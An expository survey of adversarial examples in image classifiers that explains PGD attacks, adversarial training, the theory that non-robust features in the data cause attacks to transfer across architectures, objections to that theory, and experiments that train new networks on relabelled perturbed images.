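# Non-robust features in image classifiers and why they transfer across architectures

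## Adversarial examples and why their transfer is puzzling

For an image classifier, an adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a neural network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a change computed to fool one network often fools another with a different design, even one trained on different images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed both the errors and their transfer to the data. In their account, images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse, and networks trained on similar data come to rely on many of the same ones.

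### Classifiers, architectures and datasets

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer is instead a linear classifier that turns the previous layer's output into one score per label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) calls the second-to-last layer the representation layer and each number in it a feature.

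A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image. Training sets the weights, which the architecture does not specify. It starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores match the correct labels on a set of labelled images called the training set. Researchers then measure accuracy on a separate test set.

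Three datasets recur in this literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes, including airplanes, ships, trucks and frogs. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. Ilyas and colleagues merged some of these classes into nine broad groups, such as dog, bird and insect, because it was hard to train robust networks on the full set.

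### Budgets, attacks and the two kinds of training

Write $x$ for the image and $\delta$ for the change. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm, the measure of size:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The ℓ2 norm limits the overall size of the change, so an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. The ℓ∞ norm limits how much any single pixel value can change but allows all of them to change at once. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Ilyas and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, each can change by about 0.009, a little more than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

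An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class. The standard method for both is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it for the ℓ∞ norm:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Hold the weights $\theta$ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
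3. Move every pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside. Then go back to step 2.

In symbols, with $\mathcal S$ for the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ for the return to the budget,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

A targeted attack replaces the correct label $y$ with the target class and steps down the loss instead of up. For an ℓ2 budget, each step rescales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign; Ilyas and colleagues take 100 steps of length 0.1. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. This is some evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much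 better.

Standard training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on unperturbed images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In practice, computing the inner maximum means running PGD afresh on each batch of training images. Ilyas and colleagues used both standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design. With standard training, it classified 95% of test images correctly, but 0% after PGD perturbed them within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With adversarial training, it classified 91% of the unperturbed images and 71% of the perturbed ones correctly.

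### The discovery, and the surprise of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class, and they found a barely visible change for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, labelled several altered photographs "ostrich".

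Such a change can also fool a network trained on different images, though one would expect its exact form to be an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained small fully connected networks on each. They computed attacks on one network (the source) and tested them on another (the target). At the smallest size that fooled the source, the changes raised the error of a target trained on the other half only from about 2% to between 5% and 8%. Enlarging these changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 raised the error to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%. Between networks of different widths trained on the same half, the enlarged attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time.

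Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that different networks often give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. They created adversarial examples to fool a deep network trained on MNIST, then tested them on a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had guessed at random among the nine wrong digits. If adversarial examples came from erratic behaviour peculiar to each network, there would be no reason for this agreement.

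In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much the attack directions of two networks overlap. The gradient is the steepest direction, but a change that points only partly along it may still raise the loss enough to cause an error. Tramèr and colleagues proved that there are up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions that each achieve a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's effect (here $\alpha$ is not the step size of PGD). If a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to fool a network, it has about 25 such directions. On two fully connected MNIST networks, they found on average 44 directions that fooled the source network, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%.

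Later papers often repeat the figure of 25. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), for example, uses it to argue that testing a system against every transferable attack may be infeasible. The figure deserves some caution because the ℓ2 budget was 5, which is a clearly visible change of 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. The counts were also lower, at 15 and 2, for two convolutional networks, the kind used on photographs.

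The same team also measured the distance from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Along an attack direction, the source model's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the source and target boundaries were only 0.32 apart. An attack that stops just past the source's boundary may therefore fall short of the target's, while a larger one crosses both. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations.

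Two of their other experiments bear more directly on the cause. In one, they computed the attack without a network. They took images of 3s and 7s and shifted each one along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy at telling the two digits apart fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. So a direction computed from the data alone can cause errors in quite different models.

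In the other experiment, they deliberately prevented transfer. They gave two centre pixels the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3, a cue that a quadratic model can use but a linear model cannot. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other, whereas attacks on the original digits had transferred more than 60% of the time. Two accurate but fragile models therefore need not share adversarial examples. Consistent with this, *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers and certain two-layer networks, one can construct attack directions that transfer with high probability, but many others do not transfer.

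### What the older explanations leave open

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and average weight size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so thousands of invisible input changes add up to a large change in the output. They suggested that attacks transfer because networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. This comes closer to explaining transfer than the other older accounts, and the networks' agreement on wrong digits supports it. However, they conceded that it does not cover every error that transfers. It also leaves open whether the shared weights reflect a real regularity in images or a side effect of how people train networks.

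The premise has problems too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a linear model's ordinary output grows with $n$ as well, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more non-linear along attack directions than along random ones.

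Tanay and Griffin's own proposal was boundary tilting. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary until it lies very close to all of them, with almost no loss of accuracy. They attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training sample. But such patterns should not recur in another sample, and attacks do transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Boundary tilting does not explain why two networks' boundaries would tilt the same way.

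A third group of researchers sought an explanation in high-dimensional geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1. They proved that any classifier that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the sphere has errors close to most points on it. The theorem applies to each classifier separately, so two classifiers' errors could lie in different directions.

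Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, closed part of that gap. If a smooth function generates the images from high-dimensional random noise, then most images have a small perturbation that fools both of two accurate classifiers. The result shows only that such a perturbation exists, not that an attacker who follows one network's gradients will find one, or that the two networks will then agree on the wrong class. It is also doubtful how far the geometry applies to photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concludes from measurements on real datasets that the geometry is not the sole cause of vulnerability, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

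The remaining candidate explanation was too little data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues modelled each class as a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. One example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error, but learning one that resists an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size requires on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method. Their proof needs only one perturbation per class, so in this model the same change works against different classifiers. Like the result of Fawzi and colleagues, this does not explain why attacks computed on one trained network should find such a change. Ilyas and colleagues also object that perturbed images in this model could not serve as training examples of the class they imitate, unless the attack is so strong that no robust classifier exists.

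### Fooling, teaching and sharing features

That objection concerns teaching a network rather than fooling one. Attack transfer means that an adversarial example computed on a source network also fools a target network, which is what Szegedy, Goodfellow, Tramèr and their colleagues all tested. Label carrying is a stronger property. Suppose someone perturbs images towards a class, labels them with that class even though they look mislabelled to a person, and trains a new network only on these images. If the new network then classifies ordinary images correctly more often than chance, the perturbed images carried usable information about the classes. An attack could fool two networks without carrying such information, for example by pushing images into a region where both give unreliable answers.

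Springer and colleagues distinguish a feature, which a network computes, from a pattern, which is in the images. Two networks can respond to the same pattern through different internal features. For example, the shift between the average 3 and the average 7 fooled both a linear model and a convolutional network, which have very little internal structure in common. Similar weights don't generally explain transfer either. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites evidence that the weights of different ImageNet networks are not alike, and suggests that any similarity in weights may be confined to small datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10.

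## What makes a feature robust or non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature more broadly than Springer and colleagues do, as any function that takes an image and returns a real number, whether or not a network computes it. This includes a formula for how furry an image looks, as well as a weighted sum of pixel values that no person would think to compute.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and images drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. They shift and scale each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over $\mathcal D$, then define three properties.

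A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\;\ge\;\rho .$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma .$$

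Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, for example all those within the budget $\varepsilon$, and the infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not satisfy the second condition for any $\gamma\ge 0$, so on average the worst allowed change makes the feature indicate the wrong class.

Robustness in this sense is always relative to a budget. A feature that survives a change of one pixel level may fail at eight.

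The definition also lets the attacker tailor the change to a single feature, which a real attack on a whole network does not do. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses a test closer to practice, which applies the change that most raises the network's loss and checks whether a feature of class $c$ still correlates with $c$ or now correlates with another class. This test is easier to pass, because the attack may not be the worst one for that feature.

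### Why standard training uses both kinds

In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and the sign of the sum is its answer. The simplest loss that rewards correct answers splits into one term per feature:

$$-\mathbb E\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]=-b\,\mathbb E[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb E\big[y f(x)\big].$$

In a simplified standard training loss that is a sum of per-feature terms, each feature's contribution depends only on its usefulness, meaning its correlation with the label. The loss doesn't depend on the attacker's perturbation budget, so a robust and a non-robust feature with the same correlation lower it by the same amount, and training favors neither. Losses used in practice don't separate so cleanly into per-feature terms, but they don't depend on the budget either. In adversarial training, by contrast, putting weight on a feature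 whose correlation the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

### An example with 10,000 weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple data distribution in which the non-robust feature predicts the label better than the robust one. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first coordinate $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further coordinates is mostly noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The paper leaves $d$ and $\eta$ open; $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.05$ make the arithmetic easy.

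The sign of one weak coordinate matches the label only 52% of the time, so it is almost useless on its own. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.05y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. Because this mean is five standard deviations from zero, the average has the wrong sign only about three times in ten million.

Suppose an attacker can move every coordinate by at most 0.1, a tenth of the noise in each one. Shifting each weak coordinate by $-0.1y$ changes its mean from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$, so the average now predicts the wrong label as reliably as it used to predict the right one. The first coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of at most 0.1 cannot change its sign.

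| Feature | Accuracy alone | Usefulness | Worst case at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One weak coordinate | 52% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average of 10,000 weak coordinates | over 99.99% | 0.98 | −0.98 |

A classifier must use the weak coordinates to exceed 95% accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that this limits its accuracy under attack. If a classifier errs on at most a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most $\tfrac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. The bound holds because an attacked input with a correct first coordinate and reversed weak coordinates looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class with a wrong first coordinate. A very accurate classifier follows the weak coordinates when they disagree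 with the first. They rarely disagree in ordinary inputs, but the attack makes them disagree in most inputs, which the classifier then gets wrong.

Even the best possible classifier for this distribution is fragile, so more data would not help, although it does in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe other data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate and fragile one instead.

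The model also gives a simple explanation of transfer. Any classifier that standard training produces from this distribution relies on the weak coordinates, so shifting them all towards $-y$ fools classifiers trained on separate samples. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this might hint at where transfer comes from. It is only a hint, because every classifier in the model receives the same coordinates as input. Image classifiers have to compute their features from pixels, and the example doesn't show that two architectures will compute the same ones.

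Linear classifiers trained on MNIST behaved much as the model predicts. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while robust training removed that weight. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

### Linear features and Goh's formula

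For linear features one can calculate fragility exactly, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed in a published comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Centre the images so that their mean is zero, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}]$. A linear feature with weights $a$, scaled to variance 1, is

$$f(x)=\frac{a^{\top}x}{\|a\|_\Sigma},\qquad \|a\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a}.$$

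Adding a change $\delta$ to the image adds $a^{\top}\delta/\|a\|_\Sigma$ to the feature, whatever the image was. The attacker wants to push this term against the label. Since the budget allows $-\delta$ whenever it allows $\delta$, the attacker can do equally well for both classes, and the most that a budget of $\varepsilon$ can achieve is $\varepsilon\|a\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

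$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb E\big[y f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness. The ratio in the second term is how far a unit of budget can move the weighted sum, divided by how much that sum varies over ordinary images. In the example above, the average has weights of $1/10{,}000$, which add up to 1, and it varies by about 0.051 around zero. The formula gives $0.98-0.1/0.051=-0.98$, as in the table.

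A linear feature is therefore fragile if ordinary images hardly vary along it. Tanay and Griffin also linked tilted decision boundaries to these low-variance directions, but attributed the strongest cases to overfitting. In Goh's formula, usefulness is a separate term, so a low-variance direction can be fragile and still predict the label on new images.

Goh then looked for such features in the task of telling frogs from trucks in CIFAR-10. He took the singular vectors of the data, a set of perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them, and plotted the usefulness of each against its robustness to an ℓ2 attack. High-frequency directions, which pick up fine detail, were less useful and less robust. He found directions that were useful but non-robust "conspicuously absent".

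Goh could still build them in two ways. The first was to take all the directions below a robustness threshold, orient each one towards the same class and add them up. The 10,000 weak coordinates work the same way, and Goh considers this mechanism the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The second was to blend a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. If we add 10,000 coordinates of pure noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1, to the earlier example, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the label. We then multiply this average by 100, add it to the first coordinate $x_1$ and rescale the sum to variance 1. The blend has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from $x_1$. But a shift of 0.1 in every noise coordinate moves their scaled average by 10, and the worst-case value falls to −6.5. The blend is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by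 the definition, even though its useful part is robust.

### Two objections to the definition

The blend matters for transfer. If networks were fragile because their features contained arbitrary noise of this kind, attacks would change only the noise, and nothing in the data would lead two networks to contain the same noise. Fragility would then be a flaw in the individual network, which the definition would misclassify as a pattern in the data.

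In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that the definition allows a feature that blends a robust part with a useless one, but argue that their experiments rule this out. In the shifted-label set, an attack on a blended feature would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would still fit the original class, so a new network would learn to connect it with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary images. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

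This answer shows that at least some of what the attack reversed must have been useful in its own right. Some of a network's fragile features may still be blends, and the definition cannot distinguish these from features that are useful in their own right. Goh describes finding a definition that can do so as an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that it is an important direction for research. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still lists as a key question how to identify which features are both useful and non-robust.

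Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, makes the more basic objection that the definition is vacuous. Every distribution has useful non-robust features in this sense, because for every robust feature $f$ there is a non-robust feature $f'$ that agrees with it on all the data.

Any useful feature $f$ has a non-robust twin $f'$. Real images fill very little of the space of possible pixel values, so we can let $f'$ equal $f$ on every image that can occur and $-f$ everywhere else. The twin is exactly as useful as $f$, but a tiny change to an image can produce an input that never occurs, which flips the sign of $f'$. (If the data do fill the space, $f'$ can equal $-f$ on a scattered set of points with total probability zero.) We therefore learn nothing about a dataset merely from knowing that it has useful non-robust features.

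Engstrom and colleagues replied to Nakkiran's experiments but not to this point. Their own experiments partly address it, because they concern functions that networks learn and that a second network can pick up from perturbed images. An arbitrary function need not have these properties.

Because the twins $f$ and $f'$ agree on every real image, nothing in the data can make a network learn $f'$ rather than $f$. If two networks both learn $f'$, the cause must be something common to their design or training. "The networks share non-robust features" could mean that both rely on the same fragile pattern in images, or that both extend a robust pattern in the same odd way to inputs that never occur. These are different explanations of transfer, and the definition does not distinguish between them. Engstrom and colleagues partly allow for the second, since they say that perhaps only certain architectures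 can learn the features responsible.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, restrict the term "non-robust feature" to features of the data. To test whether an attack alters such features, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random initializations. If the attack changes the copies' average output about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would, they conclude that it altered features of the data. If the output barely changes, they call the attack a "bug" of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the smallest successful attacks were bugs by this measure, while larger attacks mostly altered data features.

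This would be a circular explanation of transfer, because the measure is itself a form of transfer. But Crawford and colleagues have some independent support for it. They randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had done to ordinary images during training. The network still gave the target label to 95% of images from a standard attack, but to only 4% of images from an attack designed not to transfer.

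### Non-robust does not mean high-frequency

None of the formulas includes a term for how fine a pattern is, but people often assume that non-robust features are fine-grained noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, describes them as low-amplitude, high-frequency directions, though it calls its model an approximation.

An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies make up broad areas of colour, and high frequencies make up detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on images stripped of almost everything but their high frequencies. A person can hardly see anything in these images without rescaling them, yet the networks classified more than 50% correctly. So patterns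 that occur in ordinary images may be very useful even when people can barely see them. The experiment did not test whether these patterns are robust, but they are so faint that a small perturbation could probably overwrite them.

Other networks, trained and tested on only the lowest frequencies, still reached over 30% accuracy, although those images look like globs of colour. Yin and colleagues found that a standard CIFAR-10 network is vulnerable at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest. This explains why JPEG compression, which discards high-frequency detail, does not work as a defence.

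The frequencies that matter most depend on the images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues confined attacks to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks worked best against standard CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, unrestricted attacks acted mostly through low and middle frequencies, and people could not see even the low-frequency changes. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, but it also finds that networks for the smaller ImageNet are mainly vulnerable at low frequencies.

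Maiya and colleagues saw the same profiles with other architectures. We would expect this if the dataset largely determines which fragile features networks learn, although two networks can be vulnerable at the same frequencies without relying on the same patterns.

Robustness to small attacks also does not imply robustness in general. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 73%. Mouton and colleagues found the opposite tendency in medical images. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 28% to 61% on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded versions of the OctMNIST dataset, but on a pneumonia dataset the adversarially trained network was not the best.

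### Non-robust does not mean invisible to people

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans. Mouton and colleagues more cautiously call incomprehensibility a side effect of brittleness. It is not part of the definition of a non-robust feature, and experiments with people suggest that the claim is not strictly true.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed attacks against ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 levels, which is enough to notice. The researchers showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on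 these images than on controls with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the added clutter alone does not explain the effect. When neither option was correct, as with an airplane perturbed towards "dog", people chose the target class more than half the time. With unlimited time, they generally still saw the original class.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) dropped the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, each person saw two versions of the same picture, perturbed towards different classes, and had to say which looked more like one of those classes, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Even at 2 levels, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class only slightly more often than chance, on 52% of trials rather than 50%. A network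 that was not used to compute the attack chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

Such results warrant some scepticism. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to a wide range of adversarial images, many of them plainly visible patterns. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of that agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and reports that the agreement fell to near chance under tighter controls. This criticism applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues, because they asked people two different questions about the same pair of images and the answers changed with the question.

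The effect in people is also much weaker than in networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a strict test for adversarial examples in people, in which a small change must make an observer see an arbitrary image as any class chosen in advance. A shift of two percentage points falls far short of that. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) comes closer, reporting small perturbations that strongly change the category people see, though not towards every possible category. Adversarially trained networks produced these perturbations, but standard networks did not. This fits the idea that the features that survive adversarial training are closer to the ones people use.

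Still, even a weak response in people is relevant to transfer, because a brain differs more from an image classifier than any two classifiers differ from each other. Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks from a convolutional network with attacks from a self-attention network, which relates distant parts of an image directly and resembles the visual cortex much less. Both kinds of attack shifted people's choices, so the researchers attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images rather than to similarity between networks and brains. When people had to choose between the two kinds, they favoured attacks from the self-attention network, whose perturbations follow the edges of objects more closely.

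## Experiments that train new networks on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a new network could learn the classes from perturbed, relabelled images alone. They built two kinds of training set, and networks trained on either kind classified ordinary images correctly far more often than chance.

### Building the two training sets

On CIFAR-10 the procedure has six steps:

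1. Train a ResNet-50 in the standard way on the 50,000 training images. This is the source network $C$.
2. For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, choose a target class $t$.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to find a nearby image that the source network assigns to $t$ as confidently as possible, within an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$:
$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}L_C(x',t).$$
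4. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$ and discard $y$.
5. Train a new network, starting from random weights, on the stored pairs alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

There are two versions, which differ only in step 2. For the random-target set, $t$ is a random draw from all ten classes. For the shifted-label set, $t$ is always the next class in CIFAR-10's fixed order (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), and airplane follows truck.

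In the random-target set, a photo of a dog might be randomly assigned the target class "ship". PGD then changes the photo imperceptibly until the source network classifies it as a ship, and the photo enters the new training set with the label "ship". Another dog photo might be assigned "frog", and about one in ten will be assigned "dog" and keep its correct label. About 500 of the roughly 5,000 images labelled "ship" come from each original class, so what a person sees in an image doesn't help predict its label. The images labelled "ship" share the changes PGD made to push each of them towards that class.

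In the shifted-label set, every dog photo is labelled "frog". A new network can therefore fit the set by learning either that anything that looks like a dog is a "frog" or that the fragile patterns typical of frogs mean "frog". An ordinary photo of a dog has both the visible shape and the fragile patterns of a dog, so a network that goes by shape will answer "frog", while one that goes by the fragile patterns will correctly answer "dog".

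### Accuracy on ordinary images

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, their version of ImageNet with nine broad groups. They used an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is about as small per pixel value as 0.5 is on CIFAR-10 because the photographs are larger. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
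| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Uniform guessing | 10% | 11% |

The chance level for Restricted ImageNet needs a qualification because its nine groups are very unequal in size. Of the 203 ImageNet classes they contain, 118 are dogs. If the test set has the same proportions, a network that always predicts "dog" is right about 58% of the time, not far below 64.4%.

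However, a network could not learn to do this from the label counts in either training set. In the random-target set, all nine labels are about equally common. In the shifted-label set, the dog photos have another group's label, and the label "dog" goes to photos from a much smaller group, at most about a tenth of the total. So the 64.4% is stronger evidence than the comparison with 58% suggests, although we would need separate accuracies for each group to be sure. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem, since its classes are equally large.

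### Why the shifted-label set is the stricter test

Robust features can still weakly predict the labels in the random-target set, because an attack within the budget can move a robust feature slightly towards the target class, even though it cannot reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature $f$ that equals $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. The label is likewise $+1$ for "cat" and $-1$ for "dog".

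With random labels, half the cats keep the label "cat", and the attack raises their $f$ to 1.1. The other half become "dogs", and their $f$ falls to 0.9. In the same way, dogs labelled "cat" end up at $-0.9$ and dogs labelled "dog" at $-1.1$. The average product of feature and label is then

$$\tfrac14\,(1.1-0.9-0.9+1.1)=0.1 .$$

Without the attack, the correlation between $f$ and the label "cat" would be zero. A new network can learn from this faint correlation that a high $f$ means "cat", which is true of ordinary images. It would then classify ordinary images correctly using a robust feature, an effect called robust feature leakage.

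In the shifted-label version of this example, every cat is a "dog" and every dog a "cat". The attack lowers $f$ to 0.9 for the cats and raises it to $-0.9$ for the dogs, so the average product is $-0.9$. A network that relies on $f$ will now get ordinary images wrong. Leakage still occurs, but it is far too small to offset the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues state the aim for any useful feature in the two-class case, with $t=\pm1$ as the new label:

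$$\mathbb E\big[t\cdot f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big]\;\begin{cases}>0&\text{if } f \text{ is non-robust,}\\<0&\text{if } f\text{ is robust.}\end{cases}$$

The attack only approximates this, because it acts on one trained network's features, not on each feature separately. But robust features can hardly explain an accuracy well above chance on the shifted-label set. If anything, 43.7% is an underestimate of how useful the non-robust features are, since the new network could also learn from a misleading visible cue.

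To check which of the two rules the new network had learned, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the ordinary test images by the same shift, so that "frog" counted as the correct label for a dog. They also rebuilt both training sets with an adversarially trained source network. Perturbations within the budget seldom change such a network's predictions, so the attack should add few fragile patterns that predict $t$.

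| Source network | Random-target set, true labels | Shifted-label set, true labels | Shifted-label set, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

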